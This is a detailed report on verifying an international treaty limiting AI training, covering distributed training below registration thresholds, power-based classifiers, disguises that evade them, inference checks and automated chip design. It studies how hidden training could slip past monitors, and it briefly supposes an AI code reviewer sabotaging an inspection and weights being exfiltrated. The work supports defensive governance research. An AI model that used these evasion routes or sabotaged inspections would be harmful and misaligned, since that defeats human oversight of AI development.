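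Usage metering is less vulnerable to distributed training, at least in the FlexHEG design, where each chip's log of computation travels with its data, whether the next chip is in the same rack or on another continent. Unmetered chips would have trouble joining a run on metered ones, because Petrie and Aarne would delay unexplained outside data, for three months in their example. The participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates about every 20 minutes. Neither the log nor the delay would affect a run that uses only unmetered chips.

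Location checks work just as well when a training run is spread out, because inspectors can locate any chip that responds to them, even if it is the only one in the building. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) adds that if many chips stopped responding at once, that would itself alert inspectors. Chip registries may become more useful, because a spread-out run needs more chips, and a developer would have to get more of them past a registry that covered most of the world's supply.

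The weakness of both is that they miss many chips. Many chips already in use have no location check, and older chips can still contribute to training because Google's method works with mixed hardware. Training Pluralis-8B took more than twice the computation at which the draft treaty would require approval, and most of its contributors had a kind of graphics card that some proposed registries leave out. Training anything near the frontier this way would take far more contributors, but registering millions of gaming cards would be much harder than registering AI chips.

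### Rahman's finding and the proposed remedies

Rahman modelled how well low-communication training would work under strict rules, and concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only clusters too small to require registration under any proposed rule. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty.

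For the model, Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B offered a partial test, and its losses from compression were smaller than those assumed in the model. Other assumptions favour the evader, including a supply of fresh training text larger than anyone has yet collected from the open web. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The extra cost currently makes such a run unattractive, but a developer facing a ban might be willing to pay it.

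Rahman rated six possible responses and recommends the first four:

| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
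| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

For a treaty between states, the second column of ratings matters most, and no measure in it rates above medium. Rahman therefore proposes using the measures together, along with ordinary intelligence work such as tracing large hardware purchases. The low rating for traffic monitoring also weakens the case for Barnett's suggestion that internet providers look for suspicious patterns. Kryś and colleagues were a little more hopeful about monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges and with whom, though they too expected that developers could disguise this traffic.

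The memory limit would be a simple amendment to the draft treaty, which measures clusters only by processing speed. A site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, so Rahman would require registration for any cluster with more processing speed or more memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that the change would raise the evader's costs by roughly half for one large run. Matching the quality of the model would take about five times as many sites. Ordinary research workstations and most graphics farms would stay below the limit.

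More sites also mean more people who could report the violation. Baker and colleagues had doubts about whistleblowers in small projects, but a large run spread over hundreds of small sites needs staff to buy, install and repair the machines at each one. Rahman proposes rewarding informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Such a scheme needs no new hardware and could start at once, but an engineer in a secret state programme abroad may have no safe way to claim the money.

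A short-notice inspection of one small site could uncover evidence of the rest of the network. But closing only that site would achieve little, because Google's method was designed to keep training when sites drop out. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to coordinate visits across a suspected network.

### Whether automated research has helped so far

There is no public evidence that automated research has sped up this line of work. The main ideas date from 2023 or earlier, and Google credits Decoupled DiLoCo to a team of about two dozen people. They may well have used AI to write code, as most engineers at such companies now do, but that would not show that AI contributed to the method. But Rahman reports using language models to find literature, fit the model to published experiments and program the simulator, so AI has at least helped with the analysis of the checks.

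The problem looks well suited to automation. Researchers can easily measure whether a method reaches the same test score with less traffic, and they can try many ideas on small models. They would still need large runs to confirm that a method works with thousands of copies of the model, and nobody has published such a run.

But better methods of spreading out a run can reduce the number of chips it needs only to a certain point. If researchers eliminated the whole sixfold loss that Epoch AI's figures imply for 10,000 sites, a spread-out run would still need as many chips as a centralised one. Reducing the number further would take the kind of algorithmic progress that also reduces the number needed for centralised training.

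## Whether the checks can recognise forbidden training and research

Inspectors need to know what each chip is doing as well as where it is. The draft treaty would allow existing models to keep running but ban large training runs, so inspectors would have to tell training from inference, preferably without reading a developer's code. They would also have to recognise forbidden research, which can look like almost any other use of a computer.

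### What inspectors can observe

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Whether the work has the rhythm of training | Which model ran, and exactly how much computing it took |
| Memory use | Whether the chip holds and moves data as training does | What the data are |
| Traffic between chips | Whether chips are exchanging adjustments to a shared model | What the model can do |
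| Signed code | Which program the owner loaded | Whether the owner also ran something else |
| Sampled outputs | Which model produced them | Any work that produced no declared output |

Training and inference differ physically. A training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples, a backward pass, in which the chip works out how each weight should change, and an update, which changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as only processing it.

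The update stands out most. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update's speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read and write its memory. The arithmetic units therefore have less to do, and power briefly drops. In a large cluster, the chips all calculate and then pause at the same time to exchange adjustments, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls.

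A chip's power draw is a poor guide to how much computing it does, because the energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. In the worst case, inspectors with only a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. When they could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 H100s would have about 42,000 unexplained chip-hours a month. A run at the threshold of the draft treaty's ban takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or more than six months of those unexplained hours.

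### How well the classifiers work

Ansari reported in April 2026 that classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. The 95% figure probably measures how accurately a classifier identified the type of network being trained, which doesn't show that it can distinguish training from inference. Ansari took the figure from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which describes a classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures. The data seem to come from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which published data on 3,430 jobs, all of them AI training, labelled by type of network.

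*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed classification that protects privacy and withstands evasion as an unsolved problem. Researchers have made a good deal of progress since then.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to tell whether a chip is training a model, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected 1,404 recordings on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training.

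They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. New disguises often succeeded at first, but once the classifier had seen examples of one, it detected that disguise every time. Detection averaged 95.2% for disguises it had not seen, but only 43% to 87% for the hardest ones, which were designed with access to the classifier's inner workings. Training spread over several chips in one machine was easier to recognise than training on a single chip, with detection at 99.6% or higher.

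These results assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings, which today pass through software the owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. Using five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training. Three failed at least 99% of the time, and the fourth failed at least 98% of the time after they added a rule to detect the drop in power during an update. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a run that normally takes 280,000 chip-hours would take about 390,000 to 900,000. A run of that size would be harder to hide within the chip-hours that inspectors cannot account for.

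Classifiers like these have to learn from examples of forbidden work, so they can miss a new disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work on the monitored chip and flagged anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the samples containing hidden training, although it had been given no examples of training or of any of the five disguises. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

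If the rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours held, a data centre with 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need an automatic way to dismiss most of them. Kimpson tested the detector on only one chip, using a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and did not test it against an opponent who adapts to it. The recordings of permitted work also have to be complete and accurate. If the owner can tamper with them, the monitor may miss training without any sign of failure.

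Inspectors may not be able to put a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a simulation of a single meter on a data centre's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1% of the time. With the most effective disguise, training went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs over a whole day. In small training experiments, this disguise required about two to four times as much computation for the same result. All the power data came from a mathematical model, so the method still needs a test in a real data centre.

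The building's meter detects training by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off, and a training method without one could evade it. Automated research could be used to search for such methods, but it could also help the inspectors, because both sides can quickly measure whether an attempt worked. Disguises have so far required a lot of computing, which favours the inspectors, but a treaty body may take months to approve a new classifier.

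*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a less specific test that needs neither trusted readings nor a probe. It uses a chip's results on timed puzzles and memory tests to show whether the chip is busy with a large workload. This could help confirm that a chip is idle, but it reveals much less about what a busy chip is doing.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making some training impractical so that inspectors need not recognise it. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but an outside connection with only enough capacity for text. The chips could then answer questions but could not efficiently exchange model updates with other groups, as a larger training run requires. Low-communication training has brought the traffic needed for training closer to the traffic needed for text, so the limit would have to be lower and would protect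 less than it once did.

### Where training and inference overlap

All these classifiers are designed to identify what a chip is doing over a few seconds or minutes. Modern methods make it harder to infer from this what a project is doing over months, which is what a treaty covers.

Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to teach INTELLECT-2 to reason. In this method, the model generates attempts at problems, which is inference, and only the later adjustment of its weights is training. Generating the attempts took 80% of the computation in that run. A perfect classifier would correctly report inference on the chips that did this work.

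The rule therefore has to specify what counts. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^22 FLOP on adjusting an existing model and 2 × 10^23 on the attempts. The run is below the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training if only the adjustments count, but two and a half times the limit if the attempts count too. Counting them is safer, but then inspectors have to determine which of a data centre's outputs went to customers and which went back into training. Some outputs may go to both, because a company may want its model to learn from its customers' questions. Rahman and Tajdari's tests included programs that mix learning into inference. Their original classifier detected only 52% to 60% of these, and the improved one detected 87% to 100%.

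A finished model can also become more capable without further training, and not only by reasoning for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can make many attempts at a question and keep the best, and how developers can build software around it that lets it use tools, remember earlier work and carry out long tasks. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that works longer on each question. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but 10^24 FLOP is also where the draft treaty's ban begins.

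Existing laws do not deal with this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A now-revoked American order, which required reports above 10^26 FLOP, also counted only training. None of the threshold rules Ansari examined places obligations on inference.

Limits on training would still have some effect, since longer reasoning takes more computation for every question and may not make up for a weak model. But to limit what AI can do, inspectors would have to know which models are running and for how long, as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

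### Checking which model a chip ran

Researchers have made good progress on checking which model produced an answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then uses a random number to choose one. If the verifier has the same model, the same question and the seed that generated the random numbers, it can repeat the process and should get almost the same answer. Different chips and software round numbers differently, which occasionally changes a token.

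The verifier therefore has to know how much variation can occur without cheating. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed ways to estimate this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* and tested them on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They wanted to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre hidden in ordinary-looking answers, but the same comparison can also reveal that a different model produced the answers.

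*DiFR* (2025), on which Karvonen also worked, offers two versions of such a test. One compares the tokens the model chose and reliably detects a wrongly configured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. It needs no change to the usual software, but it tests the batch as a whole, so it cannot identify which answer was wrong. The other compares the model's internal calculations and can detect small deviations using as little as one token, without requiring the random seed to be shared.

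Under a treaty, a data centre could keep a record of its questions and answers, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on a computer that both sides trust. Rerunning 10,000 tokens takes very little computing. But the inspectors' computer would have to hold the model's weights, which a developer will be reluctant to hand over. The test also shows only that the approved model produced the recorded answers. Inspectors would still need power readings, metering or compute accounting to find out whether the chips did anything else.

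In *Beyond Training*, Ansari evaluated twenty ways of governing inference, including this kind of verification. Ansari rated each one's readiness and assessed how well it would work against opponents with three levels of resources and in four roles, such as the company running the model or one of its customers.

| Check on inference | Readiness in Ansari's ratings |
|---|---|
| Counting the tokens used for each request | Deployable |
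| Filtering a model's outputs | Deployable |
| Inspecting a model's written reasoning | Deployable |
| Suspending a running model | Deployable |
| Signed evidence that inference ran in a secure enclave | Two to three years |
| Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer | Five to ten years |
| Measuring the energy used by each request | Speculative |

Fifteen of the twenty checks are "deployable", which means only that a major company already sells something the check could build on. AI and cloud companies developed most of these tools to supervise their customers, but in a treaty the suspect is the company running the model or the government behind it. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the models itself and has ample resources, which is the case that matters most to inspectors from a rival state.

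### Why small experiments escape

Restrictions on research are even harder to check, because many important experiments have been small. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated how much computing the original paper's experiments took and how powerful the researchers' hardware was. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations, the figure Scher cited.

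The table gives some examples. The last column shows how long the same amount of computing would take on 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters.

| Innovation | What it does | Total computing | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 9 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 42 minutes |
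| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation in the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 11 hours |

All of these are far below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft treaty's monitoring begins. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing, since they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and did not require training a complete model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model among chips, took very few operations but used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. The draft treaty would require a cluster of that size to be in a declared facility.

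Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the total computation used in experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue until 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice experiments on that scale.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at full scale, innovations that companies kept secret, and post-training, so the research behind an innovation often took more computing than the table shows. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. Barnett concludes that caps on computing are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very strict, and that states would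 need other measures too, such as legal restrictions.

Automated research also needs chips to run the AI researchers themselves. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training takes. An AI researcher that writes 50 tokens a second with a model of 40 billion active parameters therefore needs about 4 trillion operations a second. Memory speed often limits text generation. If 16 H100s reached only a tenth of their training speed, they could run about 400 AI researchers at once. A workforce of 100,000 would need about 4,000 H100s, or more if it had to read long documents.

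A company with a workforce of that size could not plausibly overlook the rules on declaring clusters. But a few hundred capable AI researchers could run on a cluster small enough to go undeclared under the draft treaty. Intelligence services could probably find about 10,000 hidden chips, but they might miss 4,000. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, which looked for large, visible facilities, had located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could trace most of the chips to an owner, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, had no known owner.

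Chip-based checks are most likely to detect research that uses large experiments or a very large AI workforce. They could easily miss a small group of good AI researchers running small experiments. Such a group might progress slowly, but if it found a training method that needed much less compute, others could copy it.

### Verifying limits on research

Scher's study of research restrictions, mentioned earlier, lists 28 ways to check compliance but does not settle which research a treaty should forbid. A few are preventive measures rather than checks in the usual sense.

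| Target | Number | Example | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Search warrants from an international judge | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice, though no state has yet demanded one |
| Declared organisations with relevant skills | 12 | Full-time auditors on the premises | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978 |
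| Declared chips | 5 | Screening inference for forbidden research | AI companies already screen it for other misuse |
| The spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from spreading | Many states agreed in 2013 to control exports of software for breaking into computers |

The most promising idea for declared chips is to review training for new methods. It does not require inspectors to find the original research:

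1. A group develops a forbidden method on a small cluster that nobody knows about.
2. To build a much better model with it, the group needs a large training run, and most of the world's large clusters are declared.
3. Anyone training a model on a declared cluster has to submit the code for review.
4. The reviewers, probably AI systems, check whether the code uses a method that is both new and relevant to frontier AI. If it does, someone has probably done forbidden research.

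The review could thus detect a group when it needs to scale up. It would also remove much of the incentive for secret research, because the group could not openly use its discoveries. Workload attestation would have to confirm that the submitted code was the code that ran.

Scher acknowledges that the review does nothing about runs in secret data centres. Its value also depends on dangerous models continuing to require large training runs. If a new method made 16 H100s enough to train one, the group would never have to submit anything. The review is therefore most useful while algorithmic progress is fairly slow, and a single large improvement could make it ineffective.

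An AI system that reviews code could fail unless it understands the research well, resists attempts to trick it and has no tendency to sabotage the inspection. It may also need to be about as capable as the AI researchers whose work it checks, which could be difficult if the treaty restricts systems that capable.

Screening the content of inference might detect forbidden research earlier, while AI systems are still planning it or writing the code. Software would examine users' questions, the models' answers and their use of tools. But inference needs few chips, so Scher expects screening to give high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant clusters. States could also restrict chips to approved models, or try to keep new models from becoming good researchers, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data and testing them on research tasks. Nobody can yet reliably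 establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a model that passes the tests might still be able to do the research.

Scher and Thiergart propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years of work, but it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The refusals would not protect against someone who can retrain a model to remove them.

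For secret projects, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Perhaps tens of thousands of people now have the skills to advance frontier AI, so agencies know roughly whom to watch. If the research became a crime, many of them would stop, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses informally that the research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. An AI system that was good at research would weaken this approach, because its owner could copy it. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, especially if states sign an agreement after AI has become good at research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts.

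### Privacy, academic freedom and abuse

Checks on inference would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI research. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. People ask chatbots about their health, their employers and their governments, and a system that reads every request for signs of forbidden research could also look for other things. Scher proposes having software read the requests and report only possible violations, with people examining the few cases it flags. Fewer people would then see private material, but users would still have to trust whoever decides what the software looks for.

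Power readings avoid most of this because they do not record what anyone typed, but very detailed readings could expose a developer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a model's design, and even its weights, from physical signals such as magnetic fields. Coarser measurements should reduce the risk, and their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in every 256. The meter that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated takes only two readings a second for a whole building. Inspectors may therefore get much of what they need without collecting the most revealing data, although nobody has shown how much a rival intelligence service could learn from the rest.

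The objection based on academic freedom is harder to answer. Some of Scher's mechanisms would require researchers to register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. Universities already accept advance review of experiments on human subjects, and American law has long restricted information about nuclear weapons. But computer scientists often work openly and share code as they go, and Scher acknowledges that this would have to change in the areas of greatest concern.

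Reviewers would also have to predict where an idea might lead. The researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so a reviewer would have had little reason to stop them. A rule that permitted such work would miss some of the most important advances, but a stricter rule would forbid a great deal of harmless research. Scher leaves the boundary to negotiators, so it is not yet clear how many researchers the rules would affect. Barnett accepts that limits on research would delay benefits as well as dangers, but thinks the delay is probably worth it.

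Scher warns that governments could also abuse these powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do harm by applying them badly. The risk is much lower for a secure whistleblower channel, which intrudes on almost nobody, than for monitoring software on researchers' computers or a programme of undercover operations, which would need strong legal limits. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the consent of the country concerned, should approve searches, which would make it harder for either the host government or a foreign rival to misuse them.

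Scher also argues that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. As AI does more of the research, inspectors could shift some of their monitoring from scientists to AI systems. This would only partly avoid those objections, because inspecting an AI system's work usually means reading what its users asked it to do.

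## What automated chip design would change

The checks described so far work only if inspectors know which chips are AI chips, how to count their work and which factories make them. All three change slowly, partly because designing an advanced chip is slow and expensive. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the usual cost of a leading-edge design at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months, with a team of hundreds. If AI systems did most of this work, many more organisations could have their own chips designed, some of which might not fit the treaty's rules.

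### From specification to finished chip

| Step | What happens | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects decide what the chip must do and how fast | Agents can work out the details from a short description |
| Logic design | Engineers describe the circuits in a programming language for hardware | Agents write the code in hours or days |
| Testing | Engineers simulate the circuits and compare the results with a trusted model | Agents write the tests, but large simulations are still slow |
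| Layout | Software places and wires the circuits, and engineers revise them until every signal arrives on time | Agents run the software and make the revisions |
| Fabrication and packaging | A factory prints the layout onto silicon, and a packaging line joins the silicon to its memory | Still takes months |

Testing often accounts for more than half of design spending, because a software update can't repair a faulty circuit. A set of masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the chip, costs more than $30 million for the newest process.

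OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with the chip company Broadcom, gives an idea of how development time divides between design and manufacturing. The team took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which came in November 2025. By late August 2026, engineers had been testing real chips for three months, so the first samples took about six months to make. OpenAI planned to install a few systems by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most production in late 2027.

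That is nine months of design, then about two years before the chips exist in large numbers. If AI had finished the design in a day, the total would have fallen from 33 months to 24. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams using AI will get even the most complex designs to tape-out in three to six months. With the same two years afterwards, a project that now takes 42 to 60 months would take 27 to 30. A treaty body that monitored the factories would still have a good deal of warning.

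### What AI has designed so far

The best-known early attempt was Google's AlphaChip, which places the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories, one at a time and learns from a score. Google's researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip matched or beat human experts' layouts in under six hours. A 2022 study inside Google disputed this, finding that simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, did better.

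Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, also found that AlphaChip did worse than the alternatives. Its developers objected that the test had skipped the system's pre-training, used too little computing power and relied on older manufacturing technology. Cheng and colleagues then revised the paper, using Google's own pre-trained model, twice the recommended number of training rounds and modern test designs. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with much less computing power. Google had not fully released its data and code by November 2025, so outsiders still cannot reproduce the original result. In any case, AlphaChip speeds up only one part of the layout step.

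Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a more general system in which language models propose changes to code and a program tests each one. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents in science, lists circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that engineers had adopted the change for an upcoming AI chip. The change was a small improvement to a production design.

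Designing a whole processor is a bigger task. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* describes an AI method that designed one, Enlightenment-1, within five hours. The chip was then manufactured, and it ran the Linux operating system about as well as an Intel processor from 1991.

Design Conductor, an agent from the start-up Verkor, produced the full layout of a simple processor from a 219-word description in 12 hours. The processor would perform roughly like a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Krishna and colleagues used an academic model of a manufacturing process and do not report making the chip. The agent also made some odd mistakes. It once reasoned that fewer lines of code would shorten the path a signal travels, and corrected itself only after the layout software measured the delays.

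Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a version built on newer language models that handled tasks 80 times larger. In 80 hours it designed an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while it answers. Google had announced TurboQuant about six weeks before Verkor published the design. The agent laid out the accelerator for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can rewire after buying it. Because few servers were available for simulation, the agent could test the complete language model only on text of 64 tokens. Krishna and colleagues name human review as the main bottleneck.

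In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (October 2026), a person also chose the goals and approved the work, while agents wrote and tested the logic.

Jalapeño is the strongest evidence from a chip on its way to production, but it is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI, because OpenAI's June announcement also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between OpenAI's hardware and software teams. AI's measured contribution to the hardware is modest. It reduced the area of the chip's matrix circuits by 10% and of another group of arithmetic circuits by 8%. AI has done more for the software. OpenAI reports that AI-written code ran selected parts of one model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as its own experts' code.

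Companies now sell AI agents for chip design. The three big suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all have them, though the agents still depend on the older tools (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). OpenAI and Synopsys are developing a model to operate those tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). Agents still have plenty of room to improve, as the best one scored 16.6% on a deliberately hard benchmark that Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released in October 2026 (The Information, *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*).

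### More companies designing chips

An AI chip has a meter or a protected key only if its designer includes one. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already design their own AI chips, and Anthropic is looking into it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, describes start-ups that want to offer custom chips to many more companies. But newcomers have little to learn from, according to the article, because most real designs are the private property of chip companies.

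Cheaper design matters most for small production runs. If a design costs $400 million and its owner makes 10,000 chips, the design adds $40,000 to the cost of each chip, more than the price of an H100. If AI eliminated all of that cost except $30 million for a set of masks, the design would add $3,000 per chip. A government that wanted 10,000 unmetered chips for a secret project could then afford its own design much more easily.

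A company that used AI to design its own chips would still need someone to make them. OpenAI relied on TSMC to make Jalapeño, the first chip it designed, as most of its rivals do for theirs. A treaty could therefore require foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, to refuse any AI chip without the agreed features. The number of designers would then matter much less for enforcement, although inspectors would have more designs to examine and could not assume that one approval covered similar chips. When Krishna and colleagues asked an AI agent for the same encryption circuit on two kinds of chip, it produced two quite different structures.

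### What a usage meter should count

New designs also change what an operation is, since the latest AI chips can calculate with four-bit numbers. Shan and colleagues report that a revised Jalapeño performs 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations a second and that each computing die of Nvidia's new Rubin chip performs 17.5 quadrillion in a slightly different format, compared with 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second for the H100.

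The draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters is 16 H100-equivalents. If the rule counted every operation equally, one Jalapeño would count as 13.5 H100s, and anyone with two would have to declare them. If the rule instead gave a four-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a sixteen-bit one, a Jalapeño would count as 3.4 H100s, and four could stay undeclared. The second rule makes sense only while four-bit arithmetic is less useful for training. If researchers learned to train equally well with four-bit numbers, that rule would understate capacity fourfold. The error would be serious but limited, because numbers can't be shortened indefinitely, whereas algorithmic progress has no obvious stopping point.

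A designer can also remove operations. The TurboQuant accelerator needs a sixteenth as many multiplications in one central part of the model's calculation, so a meter that counted multiplications would record far less work for the same answers. Counting clock cycles avoids that problem within a single design, but a new chip may do much more in each cycle. Inspectors would need a separate conversion from cycles to work for every design, and they would have to measure it themselves or trust the designer.

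Some arithmetic may move from AI chips to other hardware. In another test, Design Conductor 2.0 added circuits to a network switch to sum the adjustments from several chips during training. A meter on the AI chips would not count those sums, but they are a tiny part of the total. If each copy of a model processes 10,000 tokens between exchanges, training takes about 60,000 operations per parameter, while the switch does roughly one addition.

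Analogue and optical computing would be harder to meter. An analogue chip can multiply by passing a current through a resistance and add by joining two currents on one wire. An optical chip does something similar with light. Neither has to perform the separate digital steps that a counter registers. The meter would have to record how many numbers enter and leave the analogue part, and inspectors would have to work out how much calculation each one represents. A FlexHEG interlock could still monitor the data between chips, since that data would normally be digital. Jalapeño, Rubin and Google's AI chips all compute digitally, so this is a problem for later treaties unless analogue training improves quickly.

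### Chips outside the legal definition

A rule that defines AI chips by performance gives companies a reason to design chips just below the limit. Nvidia did this without automated design. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the H20, a chip Nvidia tailored for China under American export limits, as about a sixth as powerful as its H200. Buyers can make up some of the difference by using more chips. Automated design would let many companies tailor chips this way and respond faster whenever governments moved the limit.

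The draft treaty is less exposed, since it counts a cluster's combined capacity. But inspectors have to know that weaker chips can run AI, and they could overlook FPGAs. Companies sell these chips for many purposes, and an agent can now turn one into an AI accelerator in a few days.

At present, using FPGAs would be a poor way to evade a treaty. The TurboQuant design has 5,129 arithmetic units running at 125 million cycles a second. If each unit completes one operation per cycle, the FPGA performs about 0.64 trillion operations a second, and it would take about 1,500 such FPGAs to match the peak speed of one H100. A specialised design may do better on the task it suits, but not by enough to make FPGAs attractive for a large training run.

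Chips for cars, drones and robots are a more plausible gap in verification. Verkor intends its accelerator to run a language model inside such machines, without a data centre. Few people would expect an AI chip registry to include a car's processor. But if small models became dangerous, inspectors would have to consider a very large number of these chips, and better designs would make each one more capable.

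### The factories

Designers everywhere depend on the same few suppliers, which limits how far any of these changes could go without being noticed.

| Stage | Main suppliers in 2026 | What a monitor there could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Who is designing an advanced chip |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC | The complete layout and the number of chips |
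| Finest lithography | ASML alone | Which factories could make the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies, including Samsung | Who is buying memory for AI chips |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, for both Jalapeño and Rubin | How many finished AI chips exist |

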